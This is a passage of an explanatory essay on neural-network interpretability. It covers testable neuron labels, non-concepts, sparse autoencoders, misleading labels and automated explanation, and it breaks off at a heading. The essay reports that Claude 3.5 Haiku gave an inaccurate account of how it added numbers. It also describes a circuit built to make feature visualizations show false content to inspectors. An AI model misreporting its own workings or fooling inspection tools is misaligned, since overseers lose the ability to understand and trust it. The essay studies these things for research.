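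In the opening example, an explanation's score depends heavily on which questions are asked. The bank's model approves everyone who earns £40,000 or more, and explanation B is the incorrect claim that it approves homeowners. An explanation's score is its average error, counting 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. If the questions concern only the 95 applicants whose income and housing go together, B scores 0, the same as the correct explanation. Over all 100 applicants, it scores 0.05. If we add 100 questions about the same people with only the housing entry reversed, B gives the wrong forecast for 95 of these as well as for the original 5, so its score over all 200 questions is 100/200, or 0.5.

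A definition in this form lets researchers choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks only that they report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. However, narrowing the questions cannot help single out a true explanation. When some admissible explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can increase the number of explanations that do so but cannot reduce it.

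### "This neuron detects dogs"

Suppose a researcher finds that the 20 photographs that most activate a neuron in an image-recognition network all contain dogs, and writes "this neuron detects dogs". This claim doesn't specify whether the neuron should stay inactive for wolves, or whether the network uses it to recognise dogs. A three-part version could read as follows. The numbers are invented for this example, and the researcher would write them down before the test.

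The questions concern 1,000 photographs with a dog and 1,000 without, none from the original 20. The photographs without a dog include 250 of other furry animals and 250 of things often seen with dogs, such as leads. The researcher also removes the dog from 500 of the dog photographs. Some questions involve an intervention, in which the researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero and observes the network's score, from 0 to 100, for what the photograph shows.

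Every allowed explanation has the form "the neuron is active exactly when the photograph shows X", where X is one of 200 everyday nouns, including "dog", "wolf", "fur" and "lead". This excludes "a dog, or a wolf at night, or a striped sofa", because a rule with enough such additions could fit any neuron. The neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds a level that the researcher chose using other photographs. The error for each question is the share of forecasts that are wrong.

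| Question | Answer the claim implies | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the neuron active when there is a dog? | Yes | Inactive for more than 5% of the 1,000 photographs |
| Is it active when there is no dog? | No | Active for more than 5% of the 1,000 photographs |
| Is it active after the researcher edits out the dog? | No | Active for more than 10% of the 500 edited photographs |
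| Does setting it to zero lower the score for "dog" by at least 10 points when there is a dog? | Yes | A smaller fall, or none, for more than 20% of the photographs |
| Does setting it to zero lower the score for the right answer by at least 10 points when there is no dog? | No | Such a fall for more than 5% of the photographs |

The claim also fails if another noun on the list leads to fewer wrong forecasts in the first three rows.

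Suppose the neuron responds to fur. It is active for all the dogs, but also for the 250 other furry animals, which make up 25 percent of the photographs without a dog, so the claim fails. If the researcher had taken the 1,000 photographs without a dog at random from a collection in which only 2 percent of such pictures show furry animals, the neuron would have been active for about 20 of them, and the claim would have passed that row. How strict the threshold is therefore depends on the photographs.

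The thresholds allow some errors because a detector can make mistakes. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent the property. If the neuron is active for a few wolves, it may be a dog detector that sometimes errs, or a perfect detector of "dogs and certain wolves". Geiger and colleagues describe the same choice for a network that almost implements an algorithm, because a more complicated algorithm that included the errors would match the network exactly. They suggest the simpler account may still be preferable, perhaps because simpler accounts tend to predict more. But someone could excuse any failure as a mistake by the detector, so the researcher has to say beforehand how many mistakes are too many.

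### What the word should not cover

If a claim of interpretability has to exclude some observation, the word should not apply to the following on their own:

- **Readability.** "This neuron detects dogs" was just as readable before the test as after it.
- **Information that is present but unused.** A neuron that passes the first three rows of the table but not the fourth carries information about dogs, but the test has not shown that the network relies on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a common form of this error, in which researchers can read a concept off the activations and report this as evidence that the network computes the concept.
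- **A restatement of the behaviour.** "The network calls these pictures dogs because it recognises dogs" adds nothing to the list of outputs. Lee and colleagues credit Leavitt and Morcos with a warning against such claims.
- **A story fitted to one input.** After a bank has refused an applicant, almost any detail of her application can serve as the reason. An explanation of a single decision can still be a good one if it also implies which changes to the application would have altered the decision.

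### Objections and replies

One objection is that a list of exclusions does not define interpretability. Popper's criterion has the same limit. He proposed it to separate scientific statements from others, and denied that it settled which statements were true or meaningful. The opaque program that reproduces the bank's decisions would pass any test of its forecasts, so excluding it requires deciding which forms of explanation people can understand and allowing only those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the class of allowed explanations with this in mind, and cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. The objection shows that exclusions are not a complete definition, but not that a claim of interpretability can do without them.

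Another objection comes from the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A researcher who finds the neuron still active after removing the dogs could say that the editing software left traces of them. If setting the neuron to zero has no effect, the researcher could say that other neurons may have compensated. Popper accepts that such a rescue is always possible, but holds that an assumption added only to save a theory lowers the theory's scientific standing. The researcher can also test the assumption separately, for instance by pasting a dog into a picture without one and removing it again with the same software. If the neuron was inactive for the original picture but is active for the edited one, the software is probably at fault.

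*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep to this in practice. McCann set numerical thresholds before analysing small networks that check whether brackets match, and argues that nobody can quietly weaken a claim that has missed such a threshold. One test required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of disabling parts of a network. Across five networks, the correlations ranged from −0.632 to 0.585. McCann blamed the prediction method, which becomes unreliable late in training, and replaced it. The diagnosis is plausible, because the old method also did badly on a larger language model. But the new predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors. As McCann acknowledges, a network could no longer fail the test when the predictions came from that same network.

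The test could still fail when McCann used one network to predict effects in another that had been trained separately, and it did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann then proposed that the two networks perform the same computation but that one's activations are a rotated version of the other's. This could be checked with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. An autoencoder trained on the first network reconstructed the second network's activations worse than a constant guess would have. After a single rotation, it worked almost as well as on the first network. The rotation could have turned out not to help, unlike McCann's other repair, the replacement method, which made failure impossible.

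Exploratory research can still use the loose claims it needs, which answers a third objection, that a demand for thresholds would stop people from noticing anything new. Popper saw value in untestable ideas. He thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and mentions that Newton's explanation of the tides by the moon's gravity descended from astrology. Leavitt and Morcos likewise keep intuition as a starting point, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. The researcher who saw dogs in 20 photographs was right to write the idea down. The idea becomes misleading if others cite it as a finding, or if the researcher counts the same 20 photographs as evidence for it.

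## The argument that a model's internal states are not human concepts

Someone who says "this neuron detects dogs" assumes that some state inside the network matches the human concept of a dog. Offert doubts that such matches exist. He calls internal states non-concepts, meaning that people can represent them only in terms of what they are not. If he is right, some labels are wrong because no word would fit.

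### Offert's premises

Offert starts from the number of dimensions. A layer that computes 4,096 numbers for each input places that input at a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nothing in everyday experience resembles such a space, where almost all pairs of random points are about equally far apart. The squared distance between two random points typically differs from its average by about 84 percent in a square, but by less than 2 percent in the 4,096-dimensional equivalent. With so little variation, it means little to say that one point is close to another.

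Offert then argues that nobody can see an internal state until someone has interpreted it twice. The first interpretation is dimensionality reduction, which replaces thousands of numbers with two or three that fit on a plot. He accepts that mathematicians can put a limit on the distortion this causes. The second is regularization, the preference for natural-looking images that researchers build into their searches for what activates a neuron.

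His next premise is that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to single neurons. He relies on *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and found the images that most activated particular neurons. The images for any one neuron had something in common, such as a rounded lower stroke. They then chose random directions in the space. A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and an image's score along it is the weighted sum of the neurons' values. The images that scored highest in a random direction also had something in common. The same happened with AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. They concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

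The last premise comes from word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. To answer "what is to woman as king is to man?", a program subtracts the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adds those for "woman". In an invented example with two numbers per word, "king" is (5, 1), "man" is (1, 1) and "woman" is (1, 4). The answer is then the point (5, 4). If "queen" is at (6, 4) and "princess" is at (5, 6), the program ranks "queen" first because it is nearest, but no word lies at (5, 4). Offert argues that even if the vocabulary included every English word, the best answer could be a point between words, with no equivalent in the real world.

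Offert's main example is open_nsfw, a network that Yahoo released for telling pornographic images from ones suitable for the workplace. Gabriel Goh generated images ranging from the most to the least pornographic by the network's standard. The least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery, which Goh thought most likely came from the negative examples in the training data. Offert asks what the opposite of pornography could be, since people define "not pornographic" only by negation. In his view, training had turned this non-concept into a positive concept, pastoral landscapes, and so built a human bias into the network. Users could not check this, because Yahoo did not release the training data.

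The example supports Offert's point about bias better than his point about non-concepts, because the images showed something that people could easily name. The images may also exaggerate the bias. Goh's technique used a second network to make them look natural, and that network may have added some of the scenery. The lowest possible score is also only an extreme, so the first network may classify a photograph of an office as perfectly safe without scoring it as low as a meadow.

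Offert advises researchers who need intuitive explanations to show many images instead of presenting a single one as the meaning of an internal state. He does not think this solves the general problem.

His term "non-concept" could stand for any of three claims, which he does not separate:

- **No existing word.** The state corresponds to something that people could learn to recognise but have not named.
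- **No possible human concept.** People could not grasp what the state represents, however well someone explained it.
- **No stable unit.** The network has no fixed set of states to name, and different methods divide its activations in different ways.

The number of dimensions does not establish the argument's other premises, which need their own evidence. A loan application with 20 answers is a point in a 20-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but people understand an answer such as "owns a home". Real activations are also not scattered at random, so distances between them can still be informative.

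### Pictures of what activates a neuron

When Offert wrote, feature visualizations, which are computer-generated images designed to activate part of a network, were among the main tools for studying image classifiers. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these images help people predict activations. Each trial concerned one feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Participants saw examples that activated the map strongly and examples that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

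Ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with generated examples, where guessing would give 50 percent. With ordinary photographs as examples, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and gave correct answers an average of 3.7 seconds faster. Experience did not explain the difference, since experts did no better than lay people in a second experiment with 23 participants. The generated images were therefore informative, but they were less useful than natural images despite the effort to make them look natural.

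The second experiment also tested Offert's advice, which Borowski and colleagues cite. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with one strongly activating photograph, and 91 percent of the time with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs. For generated images, the figures were 64 and 72 percent. More examples helped, though some of the improvement came from the weakly activating ones.

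All the test photographs came from the extremes, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to how well people would do with ordinary photographs. They are still evidence against the idea that people cannot grasp what these maps respond to. The examples for some maps were so varied that the maps seemed to match no human concept, and the researchers were often surprised that participants still chose correctly, so people can apparently recognise some patterns they have no word for.

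Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an image generated to visualize a neuron can also be entirely unrelated to what the neuron normally does. They added a small circuit to an image classifier. One neuron in the circuit, A, receives signals from a neuron that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. A detector in the circuit distinguishes natural photographs from images made by a visualization program, with 99.49 percent accuracy. For photographs, the detector suppresses the doughnut signal, so A responds to feathers. For generated images, it suppresses the feather signal, so a researcher who visualizes A sees a doughnut. With a similar circuit for every neuron in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The researchers also made neurons appear to represent the Mona Lisa.

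Few networks have been altered in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also examined networks that nobody had manipulated. If a generated image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same intermediate neurons as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processed generated images along largely different paths. They also proved that visualization can be guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions, which excludes a general neural network about which nothing else is known.

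These results support Offert's warning about regularization, but it concerns a method that is no longer the usual one for language models. Researchers now often interpret a language model's feature by looking at the natural texts that activate it, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. This avoids artificial images, but the choice of texts can mislead in other ways.

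### Features as directions

Many researchers agree with Offert that single neurons are the wrong units, but think that the right units exist and that people can understand them. Some neurons seem to mix unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron for which searches for strongly activating images kept producing a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, whatever the starting image. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), researchers can often find weighted combinations of neurons that encode single features even when the individual neurons do not. On this view, a dog and a bathtub can each have their own combination, and the neuron contributes to both.

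Szegedy and colleagues' experiment does not rule this out. They judged by eye whether the top images had something in common, and people can find some resemblance among almost any ten handwritten digits. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later work in which single neurons matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. So some directions are better candidates than others, and the problem is to find the better ones.

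The number of directions at right angles to one another cannot exceed the number of dimensions, but a network may need to represent far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis says that networks do this by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, which works if few features are active at once. In a small example, a layer with two neurons represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero gives the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still show which two are present, but at half strength. If all three are active with strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, as if none were present.

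Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover these directions. An encoder turns each activation x into a much longer list of strengths, f₁, f₂, …, most of which are zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is the learned direction for one feature and b is a constant. One feature may be active mainly on percentage signs, for example. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where the first term is the error in rebuilding the activation, S(f) is a penalty that increases as more features are active, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

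The formula contains no human concepts, but it relies on a human theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are rarely active and combine by addition. These assumptions resemble the prior interpretation that Offert saw in regularization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, even with more data.

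Even a correct list of features would not answer Offert if people could not understand the features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts Alien Concepts if they matter to a model's computation but nobody can translate them into human terms. According to their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle allows people to use notes, tools and good explanations, and to take as long as they need.

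Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But a person could carry out every step of a simulation by hand without understanding it, so the comparison gives their view little support. They acknowledge that they offer no arguments that their own principle is true. They also leave the complexity classes undefined, so for now no observation could refute the strong form. They present the principle as a condition for success because, unless at least the weak form holds, research on the internal workings of networks could not achieve its aim.

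### How far the features depend on the method

If sparse autoencoders uncover the features that a network really uses, then training one twice should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that determines the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

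Separate runs shared 42 percent of their features when each listed 32,768 features from the small language model Pythia 160M, but only 30 percent when each listed about 131,000 from the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical list appeared in no other list. Longer training and an older autoencoder design both increased the overlap. Earlier studies, which used smaller lists and that older design, had found more than 90 percent of features in common.

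Many features that appeared in only one list had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it could be used to identify the texts that activated the feature. The best counterpart in the other list responded to fragments of longer words, often in other languages. A feature can therefore match a human concept well and still depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up activations rather than an inventory of what the model "truly" uses.

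Leask and colleagues asked whether the features could be canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they added features from larger lists to smaller ones. Some of these improved the reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller lists had lacked information. To test whether features could be divided, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. It divided a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

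The penalty on active features helps explain such combinations. Suppose images contain one of three shapes in one of three colours. Describing a blue square takes two active features if the list has six features, one for each shape and one for each colour, but only one if the list has nine, one for each combination. If the list is long enough, the penalty therefore favours a "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a list size that suits the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

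Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best recent case that a model's internal states do correspond to human concepts. They assume that a model builds every activation from a few "atomic" features, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They then prove that any shorter list of features that still describes every activation exactly would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs. They illustrate this with a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" describe more situations with fewer words.

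Under further assumptions, a short list should contain the most common atomic features, and longer lists should keep them and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues used autoencoders to test this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger lists, the longest of which had 131,072 features. Between 26 and 59 percent of features recurred when the autoencoders learned from different collections of text. Some broad features disappeared as the lists grew but returned in the largest ones, as the theory predicts.

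These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they appear to. Seventy percent of 4,000 features is about 2,800, or roughly 2 percent of the largest list, so the figure alone is little evidence about the other 98 percent. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active features tended to recur in every run and the rarest in none, although there were many exceptions. At present, it seems most likely that a core of common features is stable, while a large remainder depends on the seed, the size of the list and the data. But recurrence does not show that the target model uses a feature, since the same method applied to similar data could repeat the same mistake. Sparse autoencoders can find readable features even in networks with random weights.

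### Circles and the points between words

Some features may not be single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They excluded features that split into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They found that the days of the week and the months each lie in order around a circle in several language models.

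While the models answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", they moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced everything outside the circle with its average value. In early layers, this shifted the models towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. So the models were using the information on the circle, and a list of separate directions would have hidden its shape. However, the circle isn't evidence of an alien concept, because people also draw the week as a circle.

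Later work changed the account of how models use the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving around the circle directly from August to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. The circle appears where the model reads "August" and again near the output, but the researchers could not reliably find it at the step where the model adds the numbers. People who recognise a shape in the activations can therefore infer the wrong method of calculation from it.

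The circle can also be used to test Offert's point between words. If Monday and Tuesday lie on a circle, a researcher can calculate a position halfway between them, for which there is no word. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the positions in between represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same small shifts, but phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway along the circle to a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction away from the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

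Uncertainty about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. When a sentence said that a flight left "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven distinct states that happen to lie in a circle.

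These experiments suggest that a point without a word may be a place the model never uses rather than a concept that people lack. In the argument about analogies, Offert concludes too quickly that such a point is a non-concept. But the evidence covers only weekdays, which are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of a continuous quantity such as colour, where the points between named shades could well mean something.

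### Concepts that people can learn

People may be able to learn the concepts they are missing, a possibility that falls between Offert's view and the view that familiar words are enough. Chess is a good test because the program AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker alternatives. They kept those that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and required that a weaker version of the program could learn the concept from example positions.

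Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four improved. With so few players, practice may account for part of the gain, and a player who finds AlphaZero's move may have reached it by different reasoning. Still, the result is evidence that experts can learn something new from a model's internal states. They learned from examples, much as Borowski and colleagues' participants did, rather than from a definition in familiar words.

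Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, that people and models should share new words for such concepts. To teach a language model a new word, they added it to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. One new word made the model's answers meet a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. People already had the ideas of length and variety, so these demonstrations don't show that people can learn a model's concept from a new word. A new word also gives a false sense of understanding if nobody can say when it applies.

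### What the evidence supports

The claim that some internal states have no existing word is the best supported of the three. The grandmasters' improvement is direct evidence for it, and the participants who predicted activations without any obvious common concept also support it. But ordinary words describe other states well, such as those for weekdays and percentage signs, so Offert's description of internal states in general as non-concepts is too broad.

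None of these studies shows that a state corresponds to no possible human concept. Such a claim is hard to establish, because a failure to explain a state may only mean that the explanation was poor. Researchers could gather evidence on this by selecting features that recur across seeds and that change the target model's output when intervened on, then training people on many examples of each. If people still did no better than chance at predicting when certain features were active, those features would be candidates for Alien Concepts. If people almost always succeeded, that would support the weak form of Explanatory Optimism, at least for the models tested.

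The claim that there are no stable units has partial support. It describes much of what large sparse autoencoders currently produce, but it may not describe the networks themselves. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the autoencoder's training, which can reach many different solutions. These differences do not show that the networks have no features to find, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that some exist.

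A researcher who has trouble labelling a feature should therefore check whether it recurs when the sparse autoencoder is trained with another seed and a different number of features, before deciding that people cannot understand it. If it does not recur, the difficulty may come from the autoencoder, and a new word would only name an accident of training. If it does recur, and interventions show that the target model uses it, it is worth collecting examples and testing whether people can learn to recognise it.

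## Readable descriptions of internal states and how they mislead

A description of an internal state can fit every example its author looked at and still be wrong about the model. In one well-known case, people could have mislabelled a neuron because their examples came from too narrow a source. In another, a model's description of how it did addition matched a method people use, but the model used a different one.

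### One neuron with three meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several collections of text for the sentences that made particular neurons most active. The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between collections. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", and someone who saw only these might have labelled it a neuron for song titles. The top sentences from a Wikipedia collection began with dates, such as 15 September 1940, and in those from novels someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

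Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. However, they found patterns about as often for random directions (27 of 33 sets), so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron stands for one concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

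The researchers trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar lists of numbers, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. In any direction, the sentences farthest along in one collection tend to be neighbours, and so tend to share a topic. Similarly, on a map, the northernmost towns in France are on a flat coast and the northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps, but "north" doesn't mean flat or mountainous.

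Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test a label on several text collections. They found some patterns that held more widely, but most were local. In the novels, 27 percent of the neuron-word pairs they checked showed a steady trend, in which the word became more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4 percent showed one in both the novels and the first Wikipedia collection.

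### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59. It described the school method, in which 6 + 9 = 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 gives the tens digit of 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model instead uses two paths, one that estimates the sum's size and another that looks up its last digit, 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the model can reach 95 without carrying, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

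Both methods give the right answer to every sum if nothing goes wrong, so correct answers cannot show which one the model uses. Some wrong answers cannot either, since a forgotten carry and an estimate that is ten too low both give 85. A reader who checks the arithmetic in Claude's account will find no mistake, because the account is wrong only about which method the model used.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models arrange numbers along a kind of spiral, which they manipulate to produce the sum. The method taught in school would be a false description of how these models add, too.

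### Scoring a label by simulation

Checking labels by hand is slow, and Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and the checking. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation at every token, which is a word or a piece of one, and writes a short label.
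2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some passages, and estimates the activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

In an invented example, a neuron's activations on the five words "We met on Monday evening" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. Given the label "days of the week", the simulator estimates 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations. Given the label "prepositions", it estimates 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation is −0.32.

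OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, reports that most of the labels for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its labels after considering possible counterexamples, but people still wrote better labels. Even a high-scoring label can fail on other kinds of text. For example, a label about songs for neuron 221 could score well if all the test passages came from Quora, and its score would drop only when someone added passages from elsewhere.

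### Stricter tests of the same labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored 0.8 or more. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. To test the first part, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, and put each into a sentence. To test the second, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

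The neurons were active on only 64 percent of the examples that fitted their labels, and only 50 percent of the examples that activated them fitted the labels. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The labels were still far better than chance, since labels paired with random neurons got almost nothing right. But among these 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate. The correlation was −0.1, although the narrow range of scores would have weakened any real relationship.

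Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score well. By their account, the simulation score uses ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five drawn at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". The five strongly activating passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label, and the mistake can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The label will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, though it is wrong about half of what it covers. Huang and colleagues' test catches the error because it deliberately includes "2001".

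The researchers also intervened on the network to test whether it uses what a neuron's label describes. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran a prompt like this while giving a neuron the activation it has for a different year, such as 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Changing a single neuron did not alter the answer in this way on any task they tried. When they changed many neurons at once, those with the best-scoring labels for a concept did about as well on most tasks as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the relevant words did far better.

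This may be partly because the labels describe single neurons, while the network seems to spread such information over hundreds of them. Still, the information was in the network, and the labels mostly didn't help in finding it.

Vague labels are also hard to test. More than 30 percent of the labels in the original collection contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A tester has to decide whether that covers tomatoes, and the label's accuracy depends on the decision. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might express such claims better than English.

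### Larger scale and harder tests

Researchers have since extended automatic labelling from neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders find, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Paulo and Belrose used a simpler test than simulation for their label about Supreme Court citations, measuring how well a model can use the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. This test catches labels that fit the wrong texts, but it will miss the error about 2001 unless it includes texts with that year.

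*Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a harder test. The researchers replaced part of a language model with a simulator that estimated each neuron's activation from its label and the surrounding text. This made the whole model worse at predicting text by about as much as setting that part's output to zero. They got a similar result with features from a sparse autoencoder, and concluded that the labels need more detail. The result does not show that each label is false, because small errors in many labels can add up until a large set of reasonable labels fails to preserve what the model needs.

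### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes a whole activation for one input in a few short paragraphs, whereas a label describes one neuron or feature over many inputs. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which starts from the idea that translating a text into another language and back should roughly reproduce the original.

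The system consists of two further copies of the target model. One round works as follows:

1. The target model reads a text. The researchers take its activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which h takes the place of a word, and writes a description z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It receives z without h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
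4. The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two activations. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the reconstructor's loss and L₀ is the loss from always guessing the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

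At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on Claude's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. Claude makes these guesses from the text alone, without seeing the activation. This warm start usually gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without a warm start, the fraction rose while the descriptions turned into garbled text.

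### How often the descriptions are false

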